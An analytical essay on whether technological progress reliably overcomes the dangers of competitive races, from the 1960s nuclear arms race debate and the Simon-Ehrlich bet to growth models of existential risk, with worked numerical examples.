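# Whether technological progress reliably overcomes the risks created by competitive races

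## The question and its origin in the nuclear arms race

A competitive race is a contest in which each participant gains by moving faster than its rivals or by taking more than they do. States race to arm, fishing fleets race for the same stock, and companies race to bring a new technology to market, as AI developers are doing now. Such races often create dangers that extend well beyond the competitors, and people have long disagreed about what brings those dangers under control. Optimists hold that technological progress mostly does so, because the inventiveness that created the danger also produces a remedy, and nobody has to slow down. The opposing view is that some races have no technical solution, so the competitors have to accept limits on what they do.

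The argument took its modern form in the United States between 1964 and 1968, and it began with nuclear weapons.

### "No technical solution"

In *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban*, published in *Scientific American*, Wiesner and York (1964) argued that more research would not make either superpower safe. Both men knew the research well. Jerome Wiesner had recently been President Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York had been the first director of the Livermore Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, before running research and engineering at the Pentagon.

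Most of their article is a technical defence of the 1963 treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, the oceans and space. In the famous passage at the end, they argued that both sides had steadily growing military power and steadily shrinking security, and that "this dilemma has no technical solution". They expected an "open spiral downward into oblivion" if the great powers kept looking for a solution only in science and technology.

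Wiesner and York based part of their case on the historical record. In the early 1950s, a Soviet attack by bombers carrying fission bombs would have caused millions of American casualties. By the later 1950s, with hydrogen bombs, the figure was tens of millions, and by 1964, with missiles as well, it was about 100 million. American military power had grown throughout this period. Wiesner and York thought that no defence the country might have built would have reduced the casualties much, so they did not blame negligence for the increase.

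In the Battle of Britain, the defenders won by shooting down no more than a tenth of the attacking force, because a bomber that lasts only about ten missions cannot deliver enough high explosive to break a country. Defence against nuclear missiles has to be far more effective. An attacker can easily have ten missiles for every important industrial target, and one warhead per target is enough, so a defence that stops nine missiles in ten has failed. The defender also starts late, because its designers cannot begin until they know something about the weapon they have to stop.

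Wiesner and York argued that although engineers can improve a defence, the other side's engineers will improve the offence at least as fast. They still called themselves optimists, and they put their hope in the test ban, then a wider ban, and then disarmament.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin generalized their conclusion. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) opens by quoting it and asks readers to focus on the kind of conclusion it is rather than on nuclear war. Hardin's example was a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from it, while everyone who uses the pasture shares the harm from overgrazing, so each herdsman keeps adding animals. Hardin wrote that "the inherent logic of the commons remorselessly generates tragedy". Better grass would let the pasture support more cattle before the trouble started, but herdsmen would still have the same reason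 to keep adding them.

This is quite a leap. Wiesner and York based their judgment about one race on nearly twenty years of weapons development. The pasture is a thought experiment, so it cannot show how many real races resemble it.

### The technological fix

The optimist in the dispute was Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who had helped to design the first nuclear reactors and who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. He coined the term "technological fix" in 1965. As Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, recounts, the idea grew out of letters that Weinberg wrote just after the Watts riots in Los Angeles. Riots seemed to come in hot weather, so he proposed air conditioners for slum housing, while admitting that the approach was superficial and possibly heartless. Soon he had better candidates, among them the intrauterine device for birth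 control and the hydrogen bomb. (He also met Hardin, during a stay in Santa Barbara in February 1966.)

In a later paper, *Beyond the Technological Fix*, Weinberg (1978) described the fix as a way to resolve a societal problem by adroit use of technology, "with little or no alteration of social behavior". Seat belts are a fix for road deaths, and better street lighting is a partial one for crime. A fix is attractive because it needs few decisions. Persuading millions of people to drive carefully is slow and mostly fails, whereas a handful of manufacturers can make a safer car.

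Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, suggested that Edward Teller, the physicist most closely associated with the hydrogen bomb, may have supplied the "nearest thing to a Quick Technological Fix to the problem of war". In Weinberg's view, the bomb frightened everyone concerned, so it would take more provocation to start a large war, even though people had not become better or more tolerant.

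Wiesner and York had drawn the opposite lesson from the same weapon. Weinberg was considering how likely a war was, while they were considering how many people it would kill, so both views could be right. A weapon that makes war rarer but far deadlier may raise or lower the expected number of deaths, depending on the sizes of the two effects. These effects are hard to separate in the later nuclear record because treaties and safeguards also played a part.

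They disagreed, however, about civil defence. Weinberg conceded that fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable", or steady only until something pushes hard enough. His best example was the peace kept by the hydrogen bomb, since whoever struck first still had a great advantage. He proposed another technology, adequate shelters, which he thought would deter an irresponsible leader and so steady the balance. Wiesner and York thought that Soviet planners would have to interpret a mass shelter programme as preparation for an American first strike, and that fallout shelters would lead to blast shelters and then to people living and working underground. Whether shelters calm the race or speed it up therefore depends on how the rival reacts, which an engineer cannot settle by improving the shelters.

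Weinberg eventually conceded that technology would never replace what he called social engineering (law, education and persuasion), and claimed chiefly that it would "buy time" for social change. Wiesner and York had objected to looking for solutions in science and technology *only*. Their remaining disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest. They differ over how often a technique is enough without any restraint among the competitors, and whether the competitors use the time it gives them.

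### Why both competitors can end up worse off

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms, A and B, compete for a market worth 10. If they take equal care, they get 5 each. If only one cuts safety, it reaches the market first and takes 8, leaving 2 for its rival. Each firm that cuts safety also adds an expected accident cost of 4, which the two firms split equally. The table lists A's result first and B's second.

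| | B keeps safety | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps safety | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A cuts safety | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps safety, A gets 6 by cutting it and 5 by keeping it. If B cuts safety, A gets 1 by cutting it and 0 by keeping it. A does better by cutting in both cases. B is in the same position, so both cut and each gets 1, instead of the 5 each would get if both kept safety.

The accident cost here is a shared hazard, a danger that one actor creates for all while bearing only part of the cost. Firms gain from cutting safety only because they share this cost. If each firm bore the full 4 for its own carelessness, A would get 4 from cutting safety against a careful rival and 1 against a careless one, but 5 and 2 from taking care, so neither firm would cut safety.

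A remedy is any technique that reduces a danger, as distinct from a common rule, which is a limit that binds every competitor at once. If somebody invents a cheap device that lowers the accident cost of a careless product from 4 to 1 with no loss of speed, both firms still cut safety, because it still pays. But each now ends with 4, not far short of 5, and nobody had to agree to anything. The optimistic view, in its most attractive form, is that such devices keep appearing.

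But the firms had a remedy from the start. In the example, keeping safety works perfectly, but firms don't do it because they would lose the market. The risk therefore depends a good deal on how much a firm loses by adopting a remedy and on the competition it faces. The same holds in fuller models of such races. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which studies competition to build human-level AI, finds that the risk depends on market structure, resource constraints and institutions as well as on technical matters.

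### Adding up the danger

In the table, the accident is a one-off loss. Many of the dangers, however, persist month after month, and economists describe these with a hazard rate. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) defines this as the risk of catastrophe per period and distinguishes it from the risk that a catastrophe ever occurs. Strictly, the hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in a period given that none has happened yet.

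Take a hazard rate of 1 percent a month. The chance of getting through one month is 0.99, and the chance of getting through a year is 0.99 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 0.886. So the chance of catastrophe within the year is about 11 percent. The usual shorthand is to add the hazard up over time into a cumulative risk, H, and to take the probability of catastrophe as 1 − e^(−H). Here H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the formula also gives about 11 percent. Keep the same hazard for ten years and H reaches 1.2, which means a 70 percent chance. (Wiesner and York used the monthly version of this sum for a grimmer purpose, to work out the chance that at least one of several unreliable missiles destroys a city.)

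A falling hazard rate is therefore not enough to make the future safe. If the yearly hazard starts at 0.12 and halves every year, the cumulative hazard H never passes 0.24, and the chance of catastrophe over all time is about 21 percent. If the yearly hazard falls more slowly, to 0.06 in the second year, 0.04 in the third, 0.03 in the fourth and so on, each year is still safer than the last, but H grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. Optimists therefore need the hazard to fall fast enough to keep H finite, which is a stronger claim than that safety keeps improving.

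An industry's growth can also cancel out improvements in safety. Weinberg illustrated this for his own industry with an estimate that a given reactor has a 5 in 100,000 chance of melting down in a given year. He thought the resulting rate for 100 reactors, 0.005 meltdowns a year, was acceptable. For 10,000 reactors the rate would be 0.5 a year, or one meltdown every two years on average, which he thought was probably too high. Reactors would have to be a hundred times safer for the larger industry to have as few meltdowns as the smaller one.

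Whether speed reduces a danger depends on the kind of danger. *State vs step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes two kinds and credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in some condition. The entry's example is asteroids, and nuclear missiles on alert would be another. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from the move to a new condition. Leaving the dangerous condition sooner reduces a state risk, but with a transition risk there is no general presumption for or against delay.

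Technologies do not always fit into a single category. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) lists synthetic biology among the step risks, but also warns that it could one day let anyone cause a catastrophe. That danger would last as long as the capability did.

Delay is useful when it allows time for a remedy to arrive. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how fast to scale up a technology that may turn out to be harmful, includes a rate at which a bad technology becomes a good one. That rate stays the same or falls as use grows, on the assumption that harms are harder to mitigate once a technology is widespread. Weinberg saw technical fixes as a way to "buy time", whereas in this model a slower rollout buys time for the fix.

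### What "reliably" demands

Technological progress can overcome the danger from a race only if it produces a remedy that meets four conditions. Failures in the dispute of the 1960s already illustrate most of them.

1. The remedy must exist. Wiesner and York saw nothing on the horizon that could stop the nine-tenths and more of incoming missiles that a defence would have to stop.
2. It must arrive before irreversible harm. Nike-Zeus, an American anti-missile system, would have reached full deployment at the end of the 1960s against the missiles of the early 1960s, "a decade too late".
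3. The competitors must adopt it. A safeguard that slows its owner down stays on the shelf when rivals do without, as it did with the two firms above.
4. Further risk-taking must not offset it. Work on missile defence turned out to be the best way to get the other branch of the business to invent decoys and multiple warheads.

A remedy with a nine in ten chance of passing each of the four steps would pass all of them about 66 percent of the time, and a world that relied on such remedies would get through five races in a row about 12 percent of the time. These figures are made up, and failure in most races means damage short of catastrophe. But because the chances multiply, it is much harder to show that technological progress reliably overcomes the risks of races than to show that it sometimes does.

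Progress can be reliable without always succeeding. The useful test is whether someone who knows only that a dangerous race is under way could count on a remedy and do without a common rule. One success cannot establish that, and one failure refutes only the claim that progress never fails, which few people hold. Judging reliability requires looking at how remedies fare across different kinds of races, including those where the technique worked and the competitors used it to race faster.

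## The argument that innovation catches up, premise by premise

Weinberg recommended the technological fix for cases where persuading people was slow. Later optimists made the stronger claim that a serious problem normally leads people to solve it. Julian Simon, an American economist, argued this from the behaviour of prices, and David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, argued it from the nature of knowledge. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has since turned it into a manifesto. None of the three was writing mainly about competitive races, so it is unclear how much of their argument applies to races.

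### The argument at full strength

Simon's version has the clearest mechanism. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981, later revised), he argues that when a growing and richer population uses more of a material, its price rises. The higher price gives inventors and entrepreneurs a reason to look for new deposits, substitutes, or ways of using less. Many fail, but eventually some succeed. The price then ends up lower than before the shortage, because people keep the knowledge they gained while dealing with it. Simon thought one step back leads to "1.0001 steps forward, or thereabouts", and that this small gain is enough.

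Deutsch's Principle of Optimism, from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), is that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge. He told the science writer John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that the only insuperable limits on creating knowledge are the laws of physics. War is an evil, so on this view people can learn how to end it.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) writes that more technology can solve any material problem, "whether created by nature or by technology". He also argues that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented.

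Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People have solved the problems that once looked fatal.
2. A growing danger raises the reward for removing it, so more people work on a remedy.
3. Knowledge accumulates, so each generation is better at finding remedies than the one before.
4. Remedies for future dangers will therefore arrive in time.

Andreessen's remarks on markets suggest another argument that doesn't depend on any of these. If buyers want safe products, competition for buyers should make products safer.

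### Five metals and a bet

In 1980 Simon put money on the track record in a bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to exhaust the planet's resources. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) sets out the terms. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and they staked $200 on each. If a metal's inflation-adjusted price fell by, say, 24 percent over ten years, Ehrlich would owe Simon $48, and if it rose by 24 percent, Simon would owe Ehrlich the same. By 1990 all five were cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

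Textbooks and newspaper columns have retold the story ever since, often as proof that scarcity is nothing to worry about. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) reran the bet from every possible starting year since 1900. Ehrlich would have won 61.2 percent of the 98 ten-year bets and 59.0 percent of the 83 bets that lasted 25 years. The 1980s were one of the fifteen worst ten-year periods for his side.

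Simon's defenders measure prices differently. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?* prices the metals in hours of blue-collar work instead of inflation-adjusted dollars, and by that measure Simon wins 54.2 percent of the ten-year bets. Between 1900 and 2019 the dollar price of the basket rose about thirtyfold while hourly pay rose more than two-hundredfold, so an hour's work bought nearly eight times as much metal. Workers did gain, but wages rose because the whole economy became more productive, so the gain is weak evidence that mining and invention overcame the scarcity of tin in particular.

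When the same analysis also leaves out the years when the United States was at war, Simon's share rises to 69.9 percent of the remaining 73 bets. The original contract had a war clause, so this is fair to Simon. But war is an odd thing to leave out when judging competitive races, because the most dangerous races lead to war.

In her Our World in Data article, Hannah Ritchie writes that ten years is too short to test either man's view. Her own view is closer to Simon's, because she finds that inflation-adjusted prices have ended up close to their 1900 levels even though the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel.

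Arithmetic partly explains how Ehrlich's side could have made an average of 10.5 percent per decade on metals whose prices hardly changed overall. A price that doubles and then halves is back where it started, but someone who bets a fresh $200 on a rise each time gains $200 and then loses $100. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski 2022) recasts the bet as a short sale, a wager on a falling price. Simon could never win more than the $1,000 staked, since prices cannot fall below zero, but his possible losses had no limit.

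The evidence from metals supports Simon fairly well over a century, but over ten years the odds are close to even, so it offers little assurance to anyone who needs relief within a particular decade. The shorter period matters more for a race that may do irreversible harm within ten years.

Of the metals in the bet, tin and tungsten fell furthest in price in the 1980s, by more than 60 percent each, and neither fall owed much to invention. The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* explains that tin became cheap after a cartel of producers went bust in 1985, and tungsten after China opened up and the Soviet Union collapsed. The institute regards such events as part of what Simon was betting on, since shortages do keep being overcome through markets. That seems fair, but it makes the bet a test of markets and politics as much as of invention.

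Ehrlich never thought that metals were the main issue. According to The Daily Omnivore's *Simon–Ehrlich Wager* (2013), he compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor. The resource that worried him most was the planet's capacity to absorb human impacts. When Simon proposed a second bet, Ehrlich wanted to bet on rising temperatures, and they never agreed on terms. Simon preferred measures of human welfare, and a later study quoted in Bet On It's *Truth Serum* found that he would have won on all but one of the indicators he proposed. Life expectancy at birth, for example, rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 72.6 in 2018. (He would have lost on skin cancer.)

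Both men could have been right about what they wanted to measure, because people can live longer for decades while something they all depend on declines. The price of tungsten would not measure that decline.

Andreessen claims that technology also solves problems that technology created, but none of his six examples is a danger that competitors created by racing. He lists starvation, darkness, cold, heat, isolation and pandemics, along with the inventions that dealt with them. The pandemic example also shows how much timing matters. Vaccines against COVID-19 arrived extraordinarily fast, but the disease had killed more than a million people before the public could get one.

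### What survival can prove

Simon also argued more broadly that if humans did not tend to create more than they use up, the species would have perished long ago. But people can only make this argument in a world where the species survived. If an earlier competitive race had ended in extinction, nobody would be here to count it as a failure.

*Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, works out the consequences, mostly for asteroids and volcanic eruptions. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe strikes during some period, and Q the chance that observers exist afterwards if it does. Among all the histories that end with observers, the share containing a catastrophe is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.2, the share is about 17 percent. Observers who estimate P from how often catastrophes appear in their own past will therefore, on average, put it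 at about 17 percent instead of 50. If Q is zero, no observer finds a catastrophe in their past, however large the danger was. The paper concludes that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly have wiped people out.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that the missing histories bias the record as survivorship bias does. A clean record is more likely if catastrophes are rare than if they are common, so it is evidence that they are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology's yearly risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 3 percent. The chance of surviving 80 years is about 92 percent at the lower risk and about 9 percent at the higher one. Someone who accepts survival as evidence should therefore reduce the probability of the higher risk from 50 percent to about 9 percent, while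 someone who sets survival aside because nobody could have observed anything else would leave it at 50 percent.

Thomas's argument seems stronger. A prisoner who survives a firing squad has learned something about whether the squad was trying to hit him, even though he could not have observed his own death. But this gives the optimist only limited support. If the risk of catastrophe were 1 percent a year, there would still be a 45 percent chance of avoiding one for 80 years, so a clean record of that length is only weak evidence against such a risk. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe over the next hundred years would be 63 percent. A clean record for one technology is also little evidence that a new one is safe. And the dispute concerns only catastrophes that leave no observers; failures such as collapsed fisheries and exploded reactors can be counted.

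### Who pays for the danger

In Simon's account, prices show people that something is becoming scarce and reward whoever relieves the scarcity. But a shared hazard has no price of its own. When a firm makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, nothing on its balance sheet changes, and an inventor who could reduce the danger may find no customer.

Simon knew this. He wanted governments to ensure that no group uses public goods without paying the real social cost, and he wanted a market where "each pays the full price to others" of what they do. The two firms in the earlier example take care under exactly this condition. But firms in a race rarely volunteer to pay, so somebody has to impose a common rule on all of them, either a tax or a liability law. Simon thought government action was needed far less often than people suppose, but his mechanism depends on it in the very cases at issue here.

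Another problem with applying Simon's mechanism to races is that some failures in a dangerous race harm other people. Simon's unsuccessful inventors fail "at cost to themselves", so a society can tolerate many of them. An entrepreneur who backs the wrong substitute for copper loses money, and everybody else carries on as before. Trial and error is an excellent way to find remedies as long as the errors are small and harm only the people who make them.

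A danger can attract effort even without a price signal, because people raise the alarm and governments and charities then pay for research. Simon allowed for this in *Resources and Population* (1996), writing that those who warn of real trouble help, and that he did not criticize honest people whose warnings turned out to be wrong. Richer societies may also choose to spend more on safety, a claim that some growth models make precise. But both routes depend on public decisions, and therefore on whether people believe the warnings soon enough.

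The argument from buyers does not depend on politics. Andreessen argues that market discipline forces a seller to change or go out of business when buyers stay away. He was writing about markets in general, but the reasoning applies to safety wherever the buyer is the person at risk and can see the danger. Airlines are the favourite example, although regulators also played a large part in making flying safer.

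The example of the two firms shows where this stops working. Cutting safety gains a firm 3 in sales whatever its rival does. It earns 8 rather than 5 against a careful rival, and 5 rather than 2 against a careless one. Suppose the accident cost of 4 now falls on customers, who know about it and pay that much less for a careless product. A careless firm then gains 3 and loses 4, so both firms take care. If half the harm falls on bystanders instead, customers pay only 2 less, and cutting safety is profitable again. With these numbers, buyers give the firms enough reason to take care only if more than three-quarters of the harm falls on buyers.

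When a car is faulty or a chatbot gives bad medical advice, much of the harm falls on customers. But an engineered pathogen or a war puts everyone at risk, and any one firm's customers are a small fraction of the population.

### Whether ideas keep pace

Optimists usually treat the growth of knowledge as the premise least open to doubt, because a discovery such as penicillin doesn't have to be made again. Simon added that knowledge benefits people other than those who develop it.

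But new ideas have been getting harder to produce. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) measures research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers. For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By the time of the study, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity has halved about every 13 years.

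This measure counts proportional improvement, which is right for this question because cumulative risk stays limited only if the hazard keeps falling fast enough. The measure is arguably harsh, since a researcher who adds the same number of transistors each year appears to be getting worse. If safety research follows the pattern that Bloom and his colleagues found, repeatedly halving the danger will require a steadily growing number of researchers and the money to keep paying them.

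Andreessen answers that AI is a "universal problem solver" and will supply the missing researchers. It may well do so, but automated researchers could also speed up work on dangerous technologies, and the firms and states that own them will decide how to divide the effort. Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism* distinguishes the belief that plenty of useful technology is left to discover from the belief that new technology will make the world better. Having more researchers makes the first belief more plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the second is true.

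In *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000), the Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon argued that societies need more ingenuity as they become more complex and fast-moving, and that the supply may fall behind. He defined ingenuity as ideas that people can apply to practical problems, whether technical or social. He regarded social ingenuity, which produces working courts, markets and agencies, as more basic, because a society without those institutions gets little technical ingenuity. Scarcity, which in Simon's account brings out solutions, can also set groups against each other and so damage the institutions that would have dealt with it.

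The idea of an ingenuity gap is hard to test because ingenuity has no unit of measurement. Simon could fairly say that critics have predicted such gaps since Malthus. But a race is a plausible place to find one, because the competitors add new dangers as fast as they can and most obviously lack a workable agreement, which is a form of social ingenuity.

Deutsch shares this kind of worry. When Horgan asked what troubled him most about the world, he said that people with evil ideologies could use weapons of mass destruction, and that nobody had a plan to defend against them. Attackers accumulate knowledge too, and Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis extends that idea much further.

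### Solving the problem in time

Even if all the premises were true, it would not follow that remedies arrive in time, and the more careful optimists do not claim that it does. Deutsch writes that optimism is first of all "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success". When people fail, he says, it is always because "we did not know enough, in time". The conclusion requires the knowledge to arrive in time, but a soluble problem can kill people before they solve it. Simon likewise conceded that "war or some new pollution may do us all in", and said that a rosy future was not guaranteed. Of the three, Andreessen comes closest to asserting the conclusion, and he offers the least argument for it.

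Some kinds of problem seem to yield to technology sooner than others. In *Three Rules for Technological Fixes* (2008), Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson argued that a fix is promising when the result depends mostly on the technology itself, when people can judge by fairly uncontroversial standards whether it works, and when research can improve a standardized technical core that already exists. Vaccination meets all three conditions. A vaccine works much the same way in a good clinic as in a poor one, and doctors can count the cases of disease. Teaching children to read fits the conditions much less well, because so much depends on the teacher, the school and the home, and educators disagree about what counts as success.

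Missile defence, the case over which Wiesner and York gave up on a technical solution, mostly fails these rules. It has a technical core, since engineers already had radars and rockets to improve. But an interceptor doesn't carry the link from cause to effect by itself, because whether it saves a city depends on how many decoys and extra warheads the other side builds in reply. People also disagree about what would count as success, since a defence that reduces deaths in a war may also make the war more likely. And nobody can fully test a defence in peacetime.

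Other races will often fail the rule about cause and effect for the same reason. A virus can evolve around a vaccine, but a rival deliberately studies a fix and hires engineers to get around it. Fixes should work best in races where the danger is an accident no competitor wants, and worst where the danger is what a competitor is trying to achieve.

The philosopher John Danaher examined the wider outlook in *Techno-optimism: An Analysis, an Evaluation and a Modest Defence* (2022). Danaher defines techno-optimism as the stance that technology "plays a key role in ensuring that the good prevails over the bad" (quoted in a published reply by the philosopher Königs). Danaher argues that defending this stance takes four controversial premises. In substance, the optimist has to say what counts as good, establish what the facts are or will be, show that good outweighs bad on those facts, and show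 that technology is a large part of the reason.

He then considers five critiques. People disagree about values, and technology may change the values by which they judge it. They get used to improvements and end up no more satisfied. The planet may not sustain the growth that optimists expect. Optimism may be irrational because it goes beyond the evidence. And technology may be insufficient by itself. The last critique weakens the argument most, because in answering it Danaher gives up the claim that innovation can do without restraint. He rejects the strong forms of techno-optimism and defends only a modest one, which Thomson quotes in *How to be a techno-optimist*. On this view, people have the power to create "the right institutions" for generating and selecting technologies, and acting on this belief with caution makes a good outcome more likely.

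Königs would redefine optimism so that it depends on which outcomes a person considers possible, how good or bad each would be, and how likely each is. This definition suits races better because two people can both expect a technology to bring great benefits on average, while one gives it a 5 percent chance of ending in ruin and the other gives it none. Both can be called optimists, but only the first has a reason to want a common rule.

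Danaher's institutions also have to act at the right moment, and David Collingridge gave a reason to doubt that they can. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society could change it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. Some doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, for example, but good evidence of harm at everyday exposures came decades later, after refiners and carmakers had built their plants and engines around it. The last country stopped selling it for cars only in 2021.

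The dilemma has exceptions. Physicists understood the main danger of nuclear weapons before anyone had built one, and some entrenched technologies are easy to replace. But a race tends to make both the early and late problems worse. Competitors hurry through the early period, when the technology is easy to change, and later none of them wants to be the first to withdraw a product that its rivals still sell.

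Collingridge advised society to choose technologies that people can correct cheaply after they discover a mistake, and to keep alternatives available, rather than wait until it could foresee everything. This is good advice for an optimist because it gives people more time to find a remedy. But a firm that keeps its product easy to withdraw usually gives up some speed or scale, so it has the same problem as the careful firm with a careless rival.

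## Growth models: when faster progress lowers total risk

Growth economists have given optimists a reason to expect eventual safety without relying on any particular invention. Aschenbrenner and Trammell argue that faster technological development usually improves the world's chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. This can hold even when faster development makes the next few decades more dangerous. Their paper has been revised several times since Aschenbrenner circulated a draft in 2019. The formulas and simulation described here come from the December 2024 version, and the December 2025 version states the conclusion more cautiously.

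### Less time at each level of technology

The simplest model in the 2024 version does not include policy. The hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, which keeps rising. Each level combines things that add danger, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, with things that reduce it, such as vaccines.

Because the world passes through each level of technology exactly once, it is possible to add up the cumulative risk, H, level by level instead of year by year:

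H = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

Here δ(A) is the hazard rate at technology level A, and dA/dt is the speed at which technology advances. Each level therefore contributes its hazard rate divided by the speed at that level.

If the world spends ten years at each of three levels, with hazards of 1, 3 and 0.5 percent a year, and then reaches a perfectly safe one, H is 0.45 and the chance of catastrophe is 36 percent. If it spends five years at each, H is 0.225 and the chance is 20 percent. Speeding up lowers the total risk in this model, even though people in the faster world reach the 3 percent level five years sooner and may well think it was a mistake.

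A permanent acceleration can lower the risk even more. In the earlier example, the yearly hazard falls from 0.12 to 0.06, 0.04, 0.03 and so on, too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe. Suppose those are the hazards at technology levels 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the world speeds up to reach level 4 in the second year, level 9 in the third and level 16 in the fourth. The yearly hazards are then 0.12, 0.03, 0.013 and so on. H never passes 0.20, and the chance of catastrophe is about 18 percent.

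Stagnation raises total risk, because a world that stays at a level of technology with any hazard at all will eventually suffer a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner and Trammell imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the century were repeated enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

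All this assumes that advanced technology eventually becomes safe. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and the two economists point out that acceleration therefore cannot make it more likely. But acceleration can make it happen sooner, and in some versions of their model it shortens civilization's life expectancy, which matters to anyone who cares about the next few centuries as well as about permanent survival. They also admit that someone who relied on this first model alone would be accelerating on "blind hope", because the model gives no reason to think the danger will fall.

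### When protection does not speed up too

The result also requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. Aschenbrenner and Trammell give a counterexample in which the hazard rate is A multiplied by x, where x falls as policies and tools make the world safer. They set x = (1 + t)^−2, so protection improves with calendar time t regardless of how fast technology advances.

If technology grows as A = (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^−1.5, and H is finite. If it grows as A = (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^−0.5, and H is infinite. The table shows both hazard rates multiplied by 0.01, so that each world starts at 1 percent a year.

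| Year | Yearly hazard, slower | Yearly hazard, faster | H so far, slower | H so far, faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 0.5% | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 99 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| 9,999 | 0.000001% | 0.01% | 0.0198 | 1.98 |

In the slower world, H never exceeds 0.02, so the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is about 2 percent. In the faster world, the chance is 16 percent by year 99 and 86 percent by year 9,999, and it keeps rising towards 100 percent even though the hazard rate falls every year.

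The slower world reaches a technology level of A = 10 in year 99, and the faster world reaches it before the end of year 4. At that level, the faster world is advancing about 65 times as quickly, so it spends far less time there. But it has had much less time to build protection, and its hazard rate is 464 times as high. It therefore accumulates about seven times as much risk while passing through that level.

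This is probably the paper's most important page for competitive races. Treaties, inspection systems and trust between rivals plausibly take years to build however fast the laboratories work, so where safety depends on them, a race can produce new technology before they are in place.

The counterexample also suggests that speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones (differential technology development) is a better policy than changing the speed of everything. Aschenbrenner and Trammell note that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that help people engineer pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding or slowing research in general.

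### Safety as something richer societies buy

In their second model, the two economists let a planner choose how safe the world is. This gives them a reason to expect the danger to fall. In an earlier article for a general audience, Works in Progress' *Securing posterity*, Aschenbrenner put the idea simply. Poor societies spend nearly everything on consumption, so risk grows with the economy. As people get richer they value their lives more and will give up more to protect them. Risk then rises and later falls, in a pattern that economists call a Kuznets curve. (Pollution is the usual example.)

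In the 2024 model, the level of technology, A, sets the most that society could consume, and a planner chooses the share x that it does consume. A share below 1 can represent bans on risky production or spending on services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β, so it rises with technology and falls with restraint, and the exponents α and β set how strongly it responds to each. The planner discounts the future like an ordinary economic agent and need not care much about distant generations.

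Survival depends on two conditions. The first is that better technology lets society lower risk without consuming less, which requires β to be greater than α. Suppose α = 1 and β = 2, and technology doubles while consumption stays the same, so x halves. The hazard rate is multiplied by 2 and then by one quarter, so it falls by half. If instead α = 2 and β = 1, the hazard rate is multiplied by 4 and then by one half, so it doubles. Society could then stay safe only by reducing consumption towards zero, which the paper treats as another way of destroying civilization.

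The second condition is that the value people get from extra consumption falls fast enough as they get richer. Economists measure the speed of this decline with a number called γ. If γ is 1, giving up 1 percent of consumption hurts a rich society as much as a poor one. If γ is 1.5, it hurts 29 percent less each time consumption doubles. The planner keeps buying safety until giving up another 1 percent of consumption would reduce well-being by as much as the extra safety would raise it. When γ is above 1, that sacrifice keeps hurting less as consumption grows, while the value of civilization's future levels off, so the planner tolerates less and less danger.

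This works only if γ is above 1. At 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep H finite. Below 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant level. Aschenbrenner and Trammell take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from the macroeconomic literature.

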